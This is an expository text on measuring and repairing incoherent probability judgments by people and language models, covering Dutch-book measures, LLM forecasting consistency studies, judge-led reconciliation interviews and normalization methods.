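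The analyst should choose both the threshold and the statistic it applies to before seeing the answers. Dragonevskiy preregistered a plan to drop a research programme if the median guaranteed profit against a group of small language models was below 0.05 per unit of stake. The medians for the four models ranged from 0.000 to 0.024. A later look at the separate checks revealed large conflicts that the median had masked. For the smallest model, statements and their negations produced a median of 0.472 in one question format. Dragonevskiy kept the original verdict and registered new criteria before the next experiment.

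### Consistency checks on language models

Language models suit these measures well. Researchers can put each question to a model in a fresh session, so that it has no access to its earlier answers, and can collect thousands of answers cheaply. They don't need to know the outcomes, so they can test forecasts about events years away.

Paleka and colleagues built such a test from ten rules, including complements, rewordings, nested events and the product rule. They generated groups of related questions from 242 questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 more that a model had written from news articles. The forecasters they tested were models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with different prompts, and most answered 5,000 groups each.

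Even o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, failed many of the checks. On the questions from forecasting sites, it failed 58% of the complement checks, 56% of the rewordings and 27% of the nested pairs. It failed 41% of the checks that compare a joint probability with the product of its two steps.

Because all the forecasting-site and news questions had resolved, Paleka and colleagues could also compare consistency with accuracy. They left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50% to everything. Among the rest, the correlation between the average logarithmic score and the Brier score was 0.62 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Since low is good on both, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The individual checks differed greatly:

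| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two steps | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product of three steps | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and complement | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The product checks predicted accuracy best, and the complement check was unreliable. General ability must explain part of the link between consistency and accuracy, since a stronger model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a test of college-level knowledge also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. The average consistency score correlated only slightly more strongly, and the number of forecasters was small.

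If consistency caused accuracy, making a forecaster more consistent should improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a procedure called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a model the original question and one or more related ones, finds the consistent prices that would earn an opponent the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new price for the original question. For two wordings of one question, it averages the two answers' log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The procedure can also run again on its own output.

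With GPT-4o mini on the news questions, the results depended on the rule used for repair. After four rounds of repair with negated questions, the share of complement checks that failed fell from 43% to 9%. But failures rose from 20% to 65% on a check that the probability of two events both happening lies within the limits set by their separate probabilities, and the average inconsistency over all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046. The Brier score got worse, from 0.185 to 0.201. It improved slightly with two other kinds of repair, to 0.175 with rewordings and to 0.173 with questions about the same event under two opposite conditions. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the procedure did not reliably improve forecasts.

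This is consistent with the guarantee that moving to the nearest coherent set lowers the total Brier score, because that total covers every question in the set, while ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the answer to the original question. If the model is worse at negated questions than plain ones, the repair may improve the answer to the negation but make the answer to the original question worse.

### Richer questions and irrelevant details

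Checking rules one at a time can miss a conflict that appears only when many answers are taken together. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to linear constraints, to find the largest guaranteed profit against a whole set of answers, per unit of total stake. This profit equals the distance measure described above, so a profit of 0.01 means that at least one answer would have to change by a percentage point to make the set coherent.

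The study gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, which could fall into one of four ranges. Alone or combined, these ranges make 14 events, such as "in either of the two middle ranges", and the model judged each event in a separate session. The study covered 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 combinations of stock and date. Including its variations, it collected 365,100 answers.

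In one set of answers, a model gave the two middle ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, which sum to 78.33%, but gave their combination 81.67%. The gap is 3.34 points. The trades that exploit it involve three tickets of equal size, so dividing the gap by three gives a profit of 0.0111 per unit of stake. The combined range received more than the sum of its parts, which is the opposite of the error in the running example.

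The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average profit of 0.0021, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had 0.1994. The differences in accuracy were much smaller, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. (Some of the models may have seen the relevant stock prices in training, which could have affected their accuracy.)

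Noise explains little of the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B, the model on which Andrews and Sarkar ran most of their further experiments. It gave answers to four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005, about a fortieth of the average profit. When they asked it every question five times, it gave the same answer each time to 95% of them, and averaging the five answers reduced the incoherence only modestly.

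Adding questions that linked two stocks more than doubled the average profit, raising it by 0.0024. Adding questions can only raise this measure or leave it unchanged, because an opponent can ignore the new ones. To allow for that, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were related. The sets about closely related events still gave higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

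Irrelevant remarks had larger effects, up to about ten times the original profit. The most damaging remarks were that the person asking felt optimistic about the stock, and that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Even mentioning a phone battery at 70%, or having had coffee that morning, made the answers significantly less coherent. The numerical remarks plausibly have this effect because the figure pulls every answer towards it. If the probabilities of an event and its complement both move towards 70%, their total rises above 100%.

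Relevant information didn't always make the answers more coherent. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range did, but instructions to count those returns and start from the proportions made the answers less coherent, as did a news headline about the company. The measure can also be used for distant events. For returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

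### Separate conversations and a single conversation

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, its incoherence fell almost to rounding error. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar contrast with questions about politics, business and war. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B with ten scenarios for each of three checks: two descriptions of one event (extensionality), nested events (monotonicity), and an event and its complement (normalization).

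When each question came in a separate conversation, the models' probabilities broke the rule in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% probability that it would not, a total of 123%. It gave an 80% probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 at some point in 2026, but a 90% probability that it would close below $140. When the questions came one after another in a single conversation, Gemini's probabilities broke the rules in only three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma's in one.

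The high rates partly reflect a strict method. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, so 50% and 51% for an event and its complement would count as much as Gemini's 123%. They also used a setting that makes answers vary at random. Each monotonicity scenario had six nested events, which form 15 pairs, and failed if even one pair was in the wrong order. The wording of some questions also allows answers to differ without being incoherent. In one pair of questions, they asked the models whether courts would "block" a set of postal voting rules and whether they would "strike down" the rules. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% could both be right.

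The drop within a single conversation is too large for these problems to explain. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but lack a set of beliefs that persists across conversations. It's also possible that a model that sees its earlier answer calculates the next one from it, as a person might. The results from separate conversations are the relevant ones for someone who asks a model one question on Monday and a related one on Friday.

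### Consistent but uninformative answers

A low inconsistency score doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks on complements and rewordings. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

Dragonevskiy's experiments show that training can produce both kinds of forecaster. In one, Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model on factual questions and penalized it for any guaranteed profit that an opponent could make from its answers. The median profit from statements and their negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, accuracy on questions that required a chain of reasoning fell to chance. Some of the collapsed answers were close to 50%, while others were extreme and consistent with one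 another but had little to do with the truth. In another experiment, Dragonevskiy added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs then avoided a collapse, and the average accuracy on new factual questions was 85%, slightly above the 83% of models trained without either penalty.

Dragonevskiy reports a measure of informativeness alongside the measure of incoherence to detect such cases. It is 0 for an answer of 50% and rises to 1 for an answer of 0% or 100%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had almost no measured incoherence within a question format, but its informativeness was also close to 1 on nearly all kinds of question, including those about invented people and objects, where it had no basis for confidence. Informativeness also needs careful interpretation, because a forecaster can be certain and wrong. The Brier score is a better check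 when outcomes are available. Otherwise, an analyst can at least include some questions with known answers.

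## Asking judges to resolve their own inconsistencies

The judge in the running example has given answers that conflict by 10 points. An analyst can't determine from any measure of the conflict which answers to change, but the judge may be able to. In judge-led reconciliation, the analyst shows the judge the conflicting answers, asks how they arrived at each one, and lets them revise their answers. This takes longer than a calculation, and the result depends on how well the analyst runs the interview, but it can reveal facts about the event that aren't in the numbers.

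### The procedure

1. Show the judge the conflicting answers side by side, with the exact wording of each question.
2. Ask what the judge had in mind for each answer and where the number came from.
3. Look for cases that one answer covers and another leaves out, and for words that changed their meaning between questions.
4. Invite the judge to change any of the answers, or none of them.
5. Record the old answers, the new ones and the reason for each change.

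The analyst has to be careful with the wording from the start. Saying "Your reasons add up to too much" implies that the probabilities for the parts are wrong, when the probability for the whole may be too low. It is safer to say that the answers can't all be right and that any of them may need to change.

The third step sometimes removes the conflict. For example, the judge may have taken "technical fault" to include faults that delay a flight until the next day, while the airline counts only flights that never leave. In that case the two questions were about different events, and the analyst should correct the question and ask it again.

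Reasons are more useful if the judge gives them before choosing new numbers, because a judge who explains a number after picking it may just be defending it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident partly because they look for evidence that justifies the answer they have already chosen. When participants listed reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one, their confidence matched their accuracy much better.

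A judge who can't decide how to resolve a conflict should be free to leave it in place. The analyst then knows that the judge's probability of cancellation is around 20% to 30%, and can reconcile the judgments by calculation. Pressing the judge to decide would produce a more precise number that reflects no additional knowledge.

With a long questionnaire, the analyst also has to choose where to start. For experts who supply the probabilities for a network of connected events, *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (2013) proposes ranking their statements by how robust they are likely to be and suggesting the least robust ones for revision. This saves the expert time, but the expert also learns which answers the analyst distrusts, so the ranking works best as a way of choosing which conflict to discuss first.

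### Two conversations about the same numbers

Suppose the judge explains that the 20% came from the airline's record of cancelling about one in five flights on this route, and that the three parts came from imagining each cause in turn. The analyst asks what the parts include that the record leaves out. The judge can't think of anything, but does find problems with the parts. The 12% for weather came from picturing a storm that closed the airport last winter, and the judge now thinks such storms are too rare to justify that figure. The 10% for technical faults included overnight delays as well as cancellations. The judge had also counted crews stranded by bad weather under both weather and "any other reason". The judge lowers the parts to 9%, 6% and 6%, and raises the whole to 21%, seeing no reason to insist on the one-point difference from the record.

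In another version of the conversation, the 20% again came from the airline's record, but the question about "any other reason" reminded the judge that the cabin crew have voted to strike in the week of the flight. There was no strike in the years the record covers, so the 20% doesn't include that risk, which accounts for most of the 8% for other reasons. The judge lowers the estimate for technical faults by one percentage point, to bring the ordinary causes closer to the record, and raises the overall estimate from 20% to 29%.

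| | First answer | Revised, if the parts were inflated | Revised, if the whole left out the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| No cancellation | 80% | 79% | 71% |
| Weather | 12% | 9% | 12% |
| Technical fault | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Any other reason | 8% | 6% | 8% |

Both sets of revised answers are coherent. The five original numbers were the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only those numbers must give the same result. For example, the adjustment that minimizes the largest change puts cancellation at 22.5%. That is close to the revised figure of the judge whose parts were inflated, but more than six points below that of the judge who had forgotten the strike.

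The main argument for asking the judge is that Koehler and colleagues' two explanations of unpacking call for opposite repairs. If the list reminded the judge of an overlooked possibility, the probability of the whole should go up, but if it only made familiar possibilities more vivid, the probabilities of the parts should come down. The analyst can try to tell which explanation applies by asking the judge to name something specific that the first answer left out. Anyone can check an answer like "The crew have voted to strike", whereas "It just seemed more likely when I thought about storms" suggests vividness.

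The argument relies on judges knowing where their numbers came from, and they may not. Someone who guessed 20% might later mention the airline's record because it sounds like a good reason. The explanation is more credible if the judge wrote it down when first answering, or if it leads to a fact that somebody else can confirm. Even a judge who doesn't reliably remember the first answer can say whether the strike is a real possibility.

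### How a revision can go wrong

The easiest way for a judge to remove a conflict is to rescale the numbers. A judge who sees that the parts total 30% instead of 20% can multiply each one by two-thirds, which gives 8%, 6.7% and 5.3%, without thinking about flights. Equal cuts to every part, or one large cut to the catch-all category, are also suspicious, especially if the only recorded reason is that the numbers had to add up. The analyst can test the revision with a question the judge hasn't seen, such as the probabilities of an on-time and a late departure. If the answers leave 30% for cancellation after the judge has settled on 20%, the revision probably changed the numbers without changing what the judge believes.

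Anchoring is harder to spot. People who start from a number tend to adjust it too little, and a judge's first answer is an obvious starting point. One sign is a small revision when the judge's reason justifies a larger one, as when a judge remembers a strike with an 8% chance of stopping the flight but raises the probability of the whole from 20% to only 21%. With many judges, varying the order of the questions also helps. If half answer the question about the whole first, the other half start with the parts, and the judges in each half mostly keep the answer they gave first, anchoring is a better explanation than anything they have learned about flights.

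The interviewer can also push the judge towards a particular answer, often without meaning to. Asking "Are you sure about the 20%?" without questioning the other answers suggests that the 20% is wrong. The record should therefore include the interviewer's words as well as the judge's. It is a warning sign if the interviewer was the first to mention a revised number or a new cause. If judges are randomly assigned to interviewers, and one interviewer's judges mostly end near 20% while another's end near 30%, the interviewers are probably responsible for the difference. Asking the judge to confirm the answers in private a few days later is another check, since a judge who only wanted to be agreeable may go back to the original numbers.

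Even a careful interviewer puts some pressure on the judge, who can tell from the interview that the answers are supposed to be coherent. Coherent answers at the end are therefore weak evidence that the interview helped. Better evidence would be that the new answers are consistent with the judge's answers to later questions, or that they are more accurate than the original ones.

### What happens when judges reconsider

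Direct tests of this procedure seem to be rare. A good test would collect packed and unpacked answers from a large group of judges, show a randomly chosen half where their own answers conflict, ask the other half simply to answer again, and compare the accuracy of the two halves once the outcomes were known.

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment. In a laboratory in Spain, 96 people answered three questions about what a well-known person would do in the next 30 days, including whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election. Participants first gave a direct forecast. They then estimated the lowest chance of winning at which May would call an election and the chance that she would actually win, and gave the direct forecast again. Their payment depended partly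 on the accuracy of their probabilities. The experiment left out the most important step, which is pointing out the conflict between a participant's answers.

Someone who thinks that May would need a 70% chance of winning to call an election, and that she has only a 40% chance, should consider an election unlikely. Gomez and colleagues therefore counted a direct forecast as inconsistent if it was on the wrong side of 50%. This standard is looser than a rule of probability, because it assumes that politicians act on their chances of success. About 30% of the first forecasts were inconsistent, and nearly 64% of the participants gave at least one.

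Answering the intermediate questions did little to fix this. About 69% of participants left their direct forecasts unchanged. Only 12.8% of the inconsistent forecasts became consistent, while 3.5% of the consistent ones became inconsistent. Participants answered in steps of 10 points, so some may have shifted their views by too little to show, but most evidently did not notice a conflict or did not feel a need to resolve it. This is a reason to show judges their conflicts directly instead of relying on the extra questions alone.

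The forecasts that changed improved by an average of 0.05 in Brier score. This is encouraging, but there were only three events, and the people who revised had chosen to do so. No comparison group answered the direct question twice without the questions in between, so a second attempt alone might have produced the gain.

Gomez and colleagues also used four formulas to calculate forecasts from each participant's two intermediate answers. Three of them beat the direct forecasts on average. The fourth, which assumed that the person would certainly act if the chance of success was high enough and certainly not act otherwise, did worse, although it was consistent with the intermediate answers. The three successful formulas gave more moderate forecasts, which helped the participants who had forecast badly and seemed to hurt the best ones. Still, about half of the calculated forecasts scored worse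 than an answer of 50% would have. On this evidence, a calculation can help more people than unprompted reflection does, but part of the benefit comes from correcting overconfidence.

### Brief training

Another way to use feedback is to teach judges the rule before they answer. In Mandel's experiment, 43 trainee intelligence analysts judged which of two groups a person belonged to. After the first eight problems, they received a short tutorial and then worked on eight new problems of the same difficulty. The tutorial taught them to draw a tree of cases. For a medical test, they might start with 1,000 women, of whom 10 have breast cancer and 990 don't. If 8 of the 10 and 95 of the 990 test positive, the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 8 out of 103, or about 8%.

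The trainees attempted each example before seeing the solution, so they could compare their answers with the correct ones. In the last two examples, they worked out the probability of a hypothesis and of its alternative. The experimenter then pointed out that the two answers added up to 100% and explained the rule that they always must.

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
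| Average total for the two groups | 91% | 99% |
| Trainees whose totals were right on all eight problems | 54% | 83% |
| Trainees who always chose the group they had rated more probable | 53% | 83% |

The last two rows leave out the three trainees who had mostly answered 50%. The worst performers improved most. The trainees' average totals spanned 88 points before the tutorial and 26 afterwards.

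Learning to subtract from 100 could explain the better totals, because the trainees had just heard the rule and answered the two questions one right after the other. It can't so easily explain why their answers also moved closer to the correct probabilities, or why their choices became more consistent when the tutorial hadn't mentioned choices, so some of the improvement was probably real. But there was no control group, so practice may have contributed, and the second test came too soon after the tutorial to show whether the improvement lasted. In earlier experiments by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, which Mandel cites, people who had learned with trees or grids of cases did as well five weeks later, or three months later in one experiment, as they had immediately after training, while people who had learned to apply the formula lost much of their improvement.

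A tree would make the conflict in the running example very hard to miss. Starting with 100 flights, the judge would put 80 under departure and 20 under cancellation, leaving only 20 to divide among three reasons whose estimates total 30. But filling in the tree in this order treats the 20 as fixed. A judge who had forgotten the strike might fit it in by reducing the other causes, when the right response was to add branches. Filling in the reasons first would favour 30 in the same way, so it is better to draw both trees and discuss the difference.

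Training can also improve accuracy. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, studied forecasters in four years of tournaments on world politics. Training that lasted less than an hour improved their Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. This supports brief training in general, but it doesn't show that better coherence caused the improvement.

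### Structure without a consistency check

Intelligence agencies often advise analysts to follow a structured method, in the hope of sounder judgments. A well-known one is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the rival explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. Only inconsistent evidence counts towards the score, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks as the most probable.

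Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH on 227 Canadians with university degrees, recruited online. In each of six cases, participants judged whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check and reports from two informants of varying reliability. One part of the design compared a randomly chosen group that used ACH with a group that used no special method. Everyone gave a probability for each explanation on a separate page and then chose an explanation.

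ACH did not improve coherence. In both groups the two probabilities added up to more than 100%, and the excess grew with the strength of the evidence, from 13 points in the cases with the least total support to 21 points in those with the most. On average, participants' choices agreed with their own probabilities in only 74% of cases, with no significant difference between the groups. The six cases formed three pairs with the same evidence but with the two explanations swapped, so a consistent judge would have swapped the two probabilities. ACH users' probabilities were off by an average of 22 points and the others' by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance.

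These participants had only a brief introduction to ACH, but an earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that trained analysts would use it better. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), intelligence analysts judged four competing hypotheses. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, those told to use ACH were less coherent and marginally less accurate than those who worked without it.

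The likely reason is that ACH has no step for comparing the probabilities with one another. An analyst can fill in the whole table correctly, give two mutually exclusive explanations 65% and 55%, and never learn that the numbers conflict. Mandel's trainees heard the rule explained just before their second test. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains their different results, but they suggest that a method meant to improve coherence should include a step for comparing the probabilities.

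### When unpacking misleads experts

Judges who reconcile their own probabilities must recognize when a newly imagined possibility deserves little weight. Philip Tetlock's work on political experts gives some reason to doubt that they will. Econlib (2006) describes an exercise from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* in which experts imagined ways that Canada might break up and possible futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for the Canadian possibilities was 158%.

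The experts had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their accuracy fell. The effect was largest for specialists in the topic whom Tetlock called foxes because they draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. More committed theorists tended to dismiss odd scenarios, which protected them. Two topics are a small basis for conclusions about accuracy, since a country that stays together in one period may still have been at real risk of breaking up. But Tetlock and Lebow reached a similar conclusion about past events in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001): the more effort experts put into imagining how history could have gone differently, the more they risked giving too many scenarios too much probability.

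The 158% total shows how strongly unpacking can affect experts, but not how well they can repair their answers once they see such a total. It also counts against treating the longer list as the better-informed answer, which is tempting in an interview because the judge has just spent several minutes thinking about the parts. Tetlock and Lebow describe good judgment as balancing the intuitions that different ways of asking a question bring out. This means giving the whole the same attention as the parts. After asking what could cause a cancellation, the analyst should ask what would have to go right for the flight to leave, and how often such flights have left in the past.

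### Advice in elicitation protocols

Formal protocols for collecting expert judgments already include several parts of this procedure. In SHELF, a package of guidance and templates by O'Hagan and Oakley, a facilitator leads the session and shows experts what their judgments imply so that they can revise them. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes a session that used SHELF templates. The facilitator warned the expert about anchoring and other biases and went through three practice questions, including one about the rent of one-bedroom properties in Sheffield. A form recorded the purpose of the session, the training, and the definition of the quantity being judged. If answers later conflict, the analyst can check whether the expert kept to the written definition.

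The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has experts answer privately, discuss one another's answers, and then answer privately again. The private second round limits the pressure to agree with the group. But the discussion mainly covers differences between experts, so an analyst who wants to find conflicts within one expert's answers has to add redundant questions.

The review *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends giving experts feedback about particular events rather than their general ability to give probabilities. By that standard, telling an expert "your three reasons add up to 30%, but you gave 20% for the whole" is more useful than saying "you tend to be inconsistent." The review also lists four conditions that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff considered necessary for improving such judgments: plenty of practice on similar tasks, clear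 outcomes, task-specific feedback, and an open admission that there is something to learn.

Experts on rare events can seldom learn from outcomes, because they may wait decades to find out whether they were right. An analyst can give them feedback on coherence within minutes, and they can practise on everyday questions first. But feedback on coherence can teach them only to be consistent.

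## Rescaling probabilities so that they add up

Some conflicts survive the interview, and with published estimates there may be no judge to ask. The analyst then has to repair the numbers by calculation. The simplest method is normalization, which divides each probability in a partition by the total:

new p_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

In the running example, the three reasons and the complement total 110%, so dividing each by 1.1 puts the probability of cancellation at 27.3%. An analyst who wants to keep the judge's 20% for cancellation can instead multiply only the three reasons by 20/30. One who trusts the probabilities of the reasons can keep them, raise cancellation to 30% and lower the complement to 70%. An analyst can also subtract the same amount from all four probabilities.

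| Repair | Weather | Technical fault | Other reason | Cancellation | No cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the judge's answers) | 12% | 10% | 8% | 20% | 80% |
| Scale the parts to the whole | 8% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 20% | 80% |
| Trust the parts | 12% | 10% | 8% | 30% | 70% |
| Divide all four cases by 1.1 | 10.9% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Subtract 2.5 points from all four cases | 9.5% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 22.5% | 77.5% |

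All four repairs produce coherent sets, so the choice among them depends on how the judge's answers went wrong.

### Equal factors and equal amounts

Normalization gives the right probabilities if the judge inflated every probability by the same factor. If each one is 1.1 times what it should be, the total is 110%, and dividing each one by the total removes the error. Equal subtraction is right if every probability is too high by the same number of percentage points.

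The two methods can differ a lot. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines an epidemiologist who gives 50% to a flu pandemic in a certain year and 10% to no pandemic. Adding 20 points to each answer gives 70% and 30%, while normalization gives 83% and 17%. When two such answers total less than 100%, as here, normalization produces the more extreme result. When they total more than 100%, equal subtraction does. (On a single partition, equal subtraction is also the least-squares repair.)

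Equal subtraction can produce negative probabilities. The Tel Aviv physicians' four average judgments for the heart attack patient totalled 164%, with death in hospital at 14%. Subtracting 16 points from each puts the probability of death in hospital at −2%. Normalization gives 8.5% and never produces a negative number, but it leaves any answer of 0% at zero, even if the judge only meant "very unlikely".

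The answers may not all be off by a common factor or a common amount. In the simple recall model in *Surprisingly Rational*, a misreading rate of 5% makes the average estimate 5 points plus 0.9 times the true frequency. This raises probabilities below 50% and lowers those above it. True frequencies of 7.8%, 5.6% and 3.3% for the three reasons would produce, on average, exactly the judge's five answers. Cancellation would then have a true frequency of 16.7%, lower than every figure for it in the table. The correct repair would be to subtract 5 points from each answer and divide by 0.9, but an analyst would need good evidence for the model before using it, and a single set of answers also contains chance variation.

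### When normalization recovers relative support

Under support theory, the result depends on what the judge compared each case with. Suppose a flight is late for one of three exclusive reasons, for which the judge has support of 60, 30 and 10. The judge considers each reason separately, against the other two packed into "something else". If the packed alternative keeps the full support of its members, the answers are 60%, 30% and 10%, and need no repair. If it keeps only half, they are

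60 / (60 + 20) = 75%

30 / (30 + 35) = 46%

10 / (10 + 45) = 18%

The answers total 139%, and normalization turns them into 54%, 33% and 13%. These add up to 100%, but they understate the leading reason and overstate the other two because packing inflated the answers unequally, by a factor of 1.25 for the leading reason, 1.54 for the next and 1.82 for the last. The less support a reason has, the more packing inflates its answer, because its alternative has more support for packing to remove.

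In this example packing has doubled the odds of every reason, so the analyst should rescale the odds instead. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Halving those odds gives 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and halving the odds of the other two reasons gives 30% and 10%. The analyst doesn't need to know the factor in advance, because only one factor makes the three probabilities total 100%. This method assumes that packing removes the same proportion of support from every alternative.

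Normalization recovers relative support when each answer is the support for a case divided by the same number. This holds if all the cases have equal support, and nearly holds if there are many cases with a little support each, because each is then compared with almost the same alternative. It also holds if the judge rates the strength of the evidence for each case or says how many times as likely one case is as another.

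### The same flight on two lists

Even then, normalization recovers only the support for the cases as the questionnaire describes them. For example, one questionnaire might list the three reasons for cancellation and treat departure as a single case, while another might keep cancellation as one case and divide departure into on time, up to an hour late and more than an hour late.

| | Cancellation unpacked | Departure unpacked |
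|---|---|---|
| Answers for cancellation | 12%, 10%, 8% | 20% |
| Answers for departure | 75% | 35%, 30%, 30% |
| Total | 105% | 115% |
| Cancellation after normalization | 30/105 = 28.6% | 20/115 = 17.4% |

Both sets now total 100%, but normalization has slightly widened the gap between their probabilities of cancellation for the same flight, from 10 points to 11. Dividing a list by its total can't change the ratio of cancellation to departure, which is 30 to 75 on the first list and 20 to 95 on the second. An analyst who had used only one of the questionnaires would see a coherent set of probabilities and no sign of a problem.

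*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five experimental studies in which people's probabilities leaned towards equal shares for whatever cases the analyst listed. It proposes that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. Knowing more about the subject reduced the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. The size of such effects is less certain. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, summarizes Ding and Feldman's 603-participant replication of a 2003 study. The replication found an effect of the list in most scenarios, but of eleven estimates, seven were smaller than the originals and two were indistinguishable from zero.

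*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the pull towards equal shares by treating a judgment as a weighted average of the support for an event and an equal share. If the weights are the same for both lists, an analyst who has used both can estimate them. Equal shares would give cancellation 75% on the first list, where it takes up three of the four cases, and 25% on the second, a difference of 50 points. The normalized answers differ by 11.2 points, so equal shares have a weight of about 22% (11.2/50). Removing their effect leaves 15.2% for cancellation on either list. That is lower than both normalized figures, so if the model is right, averaging the two would not remove the bias.

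### Requiring a total of 100%

An analyst can tell the judge at the outset that the answers must total 100%, instead of rescaling them afterwards. The advantage is that the person who knows about flights makes the adjustment. A judge who doubts only the figure for technical faults can lower that one, whereas rescaling lowers all of them.

The instruction also removes a misunderstanding. Riege, Sulutvedt and Teigen (2014), in *Format dependent probabilities*, gave 30 psychology students in Oslo ten problems with four or five possible outcomes each, all visible on one screen. Several students said afterwards that they had been unsure whether the 100% rule applied. The format of the answers made a large difference:

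| | Students thought of their own numbers | Students chose from a 0–100% scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average total, four outcomes | 121% | 155% |
| Average total, five outcomes | 123% | 193% |
| Problems with a total of exactly 100% | 53% | 15% |

Eye tracking showed that the students who thought of their own numbers looked back and forth between the outcomes about twice as often as the students with scales, who seem to have judged each outcome largely on its own. Riege and Teigen (2013), in *Additivity neglect in probability estimates*, had already found the same effect of format in written answers. Normalization would bring both groups' totals to 100%, but it can't replace the comparisons that the students with scales mostly didn't make.

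Very large totals make it doubtful that the judge was giving probabilities. Riege and colleagues describe a Norwegian television programme in which four music professionals estimated the chances of 25 countries in the 2010 Eurovision Song Contest. Their totals were 1301%, 186%, 977% and 676%. If the first two professionals had both given the same song 50%, normalization would turn this into 3.8% for one and 27% for the other. The professionals had probably rated how good each song was, so normalization may preserve their rankings without producing probabilities they would accept. Asking them to divide 100 points among the songs would have been better.

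When probabilities are forced to add up, the analyst can no longer use their total to detect an inconsistency, and the numbers may not reflect how certain the judge feels. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* cites experiments on a raffle in which a person holds 22 tickets and rivals hold 56 in total. People's nonnumerical ratings of certainty and their decisions depended on whether one rival held many of the 56 or several rivals held equal numbers, although the chance of winning was the same.

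Nor does a forced total remove the influence of the list. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) proposes a formula in which a person with private probabilities π reports

reported p_i = π_i^λ / (π_1^λ + π_2^λ + … + π_n^λ)

The reports total 100% on any list, so normalizing them would not change them. They are accurate if λ is 1, but if λ is between 0 and 1, splitting an event into parts increases the total probability reported for it. For example, if λ is 0.5 and the judge privately gives cancellation 20%, made up of 8%, 7% and 5% for the three reasons, the judge would report 33% for cancellation on a list with two cases and 46% on a list that separates the reasons.

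Few experiments with people seem to compare normalized answers directly with answers that were required to total 100%, but *Beyond Calibration* includes such a comparison for AI models. The models assigned one of three labels to each of 160 short texts. They answered a separate yes/no question about each label, and also a single question that divided 100% among the three. Jev's separate answers totalled 114% on average and differed from its forced answers by 9.1 points per label. Normalizing them increased the difference slightly, to 9.6 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, whose separate answers totalled only 71%, normalization reduced the difference from 13.1 points to 8.5. An analyst therefore can't assume that normalized answers can substitute for forced ones. The comparison doesn't show which are more accurate.

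Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, with probabilities that always total 100%. When they merged options into one, the smallest model gave the merged option 11.5 points less on average than it had given its members. Asked where a guitar was in relation to a dog, it gave "upper left" 98%, but gave "upper left or bottom right" only 31%. The largest model's average shortfall was 5.4 points. Training the smallest model on the correct answers made it more accurate but left a shortfall of 12.3 points.

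Noh and colleagues also removed one option at a time. If normalization described how the models redistribute probability, the probabilities of the remaining options would keep the same ratios. In the smallest model, an average of 6.4 points of probability ended up on different options than under normalization.

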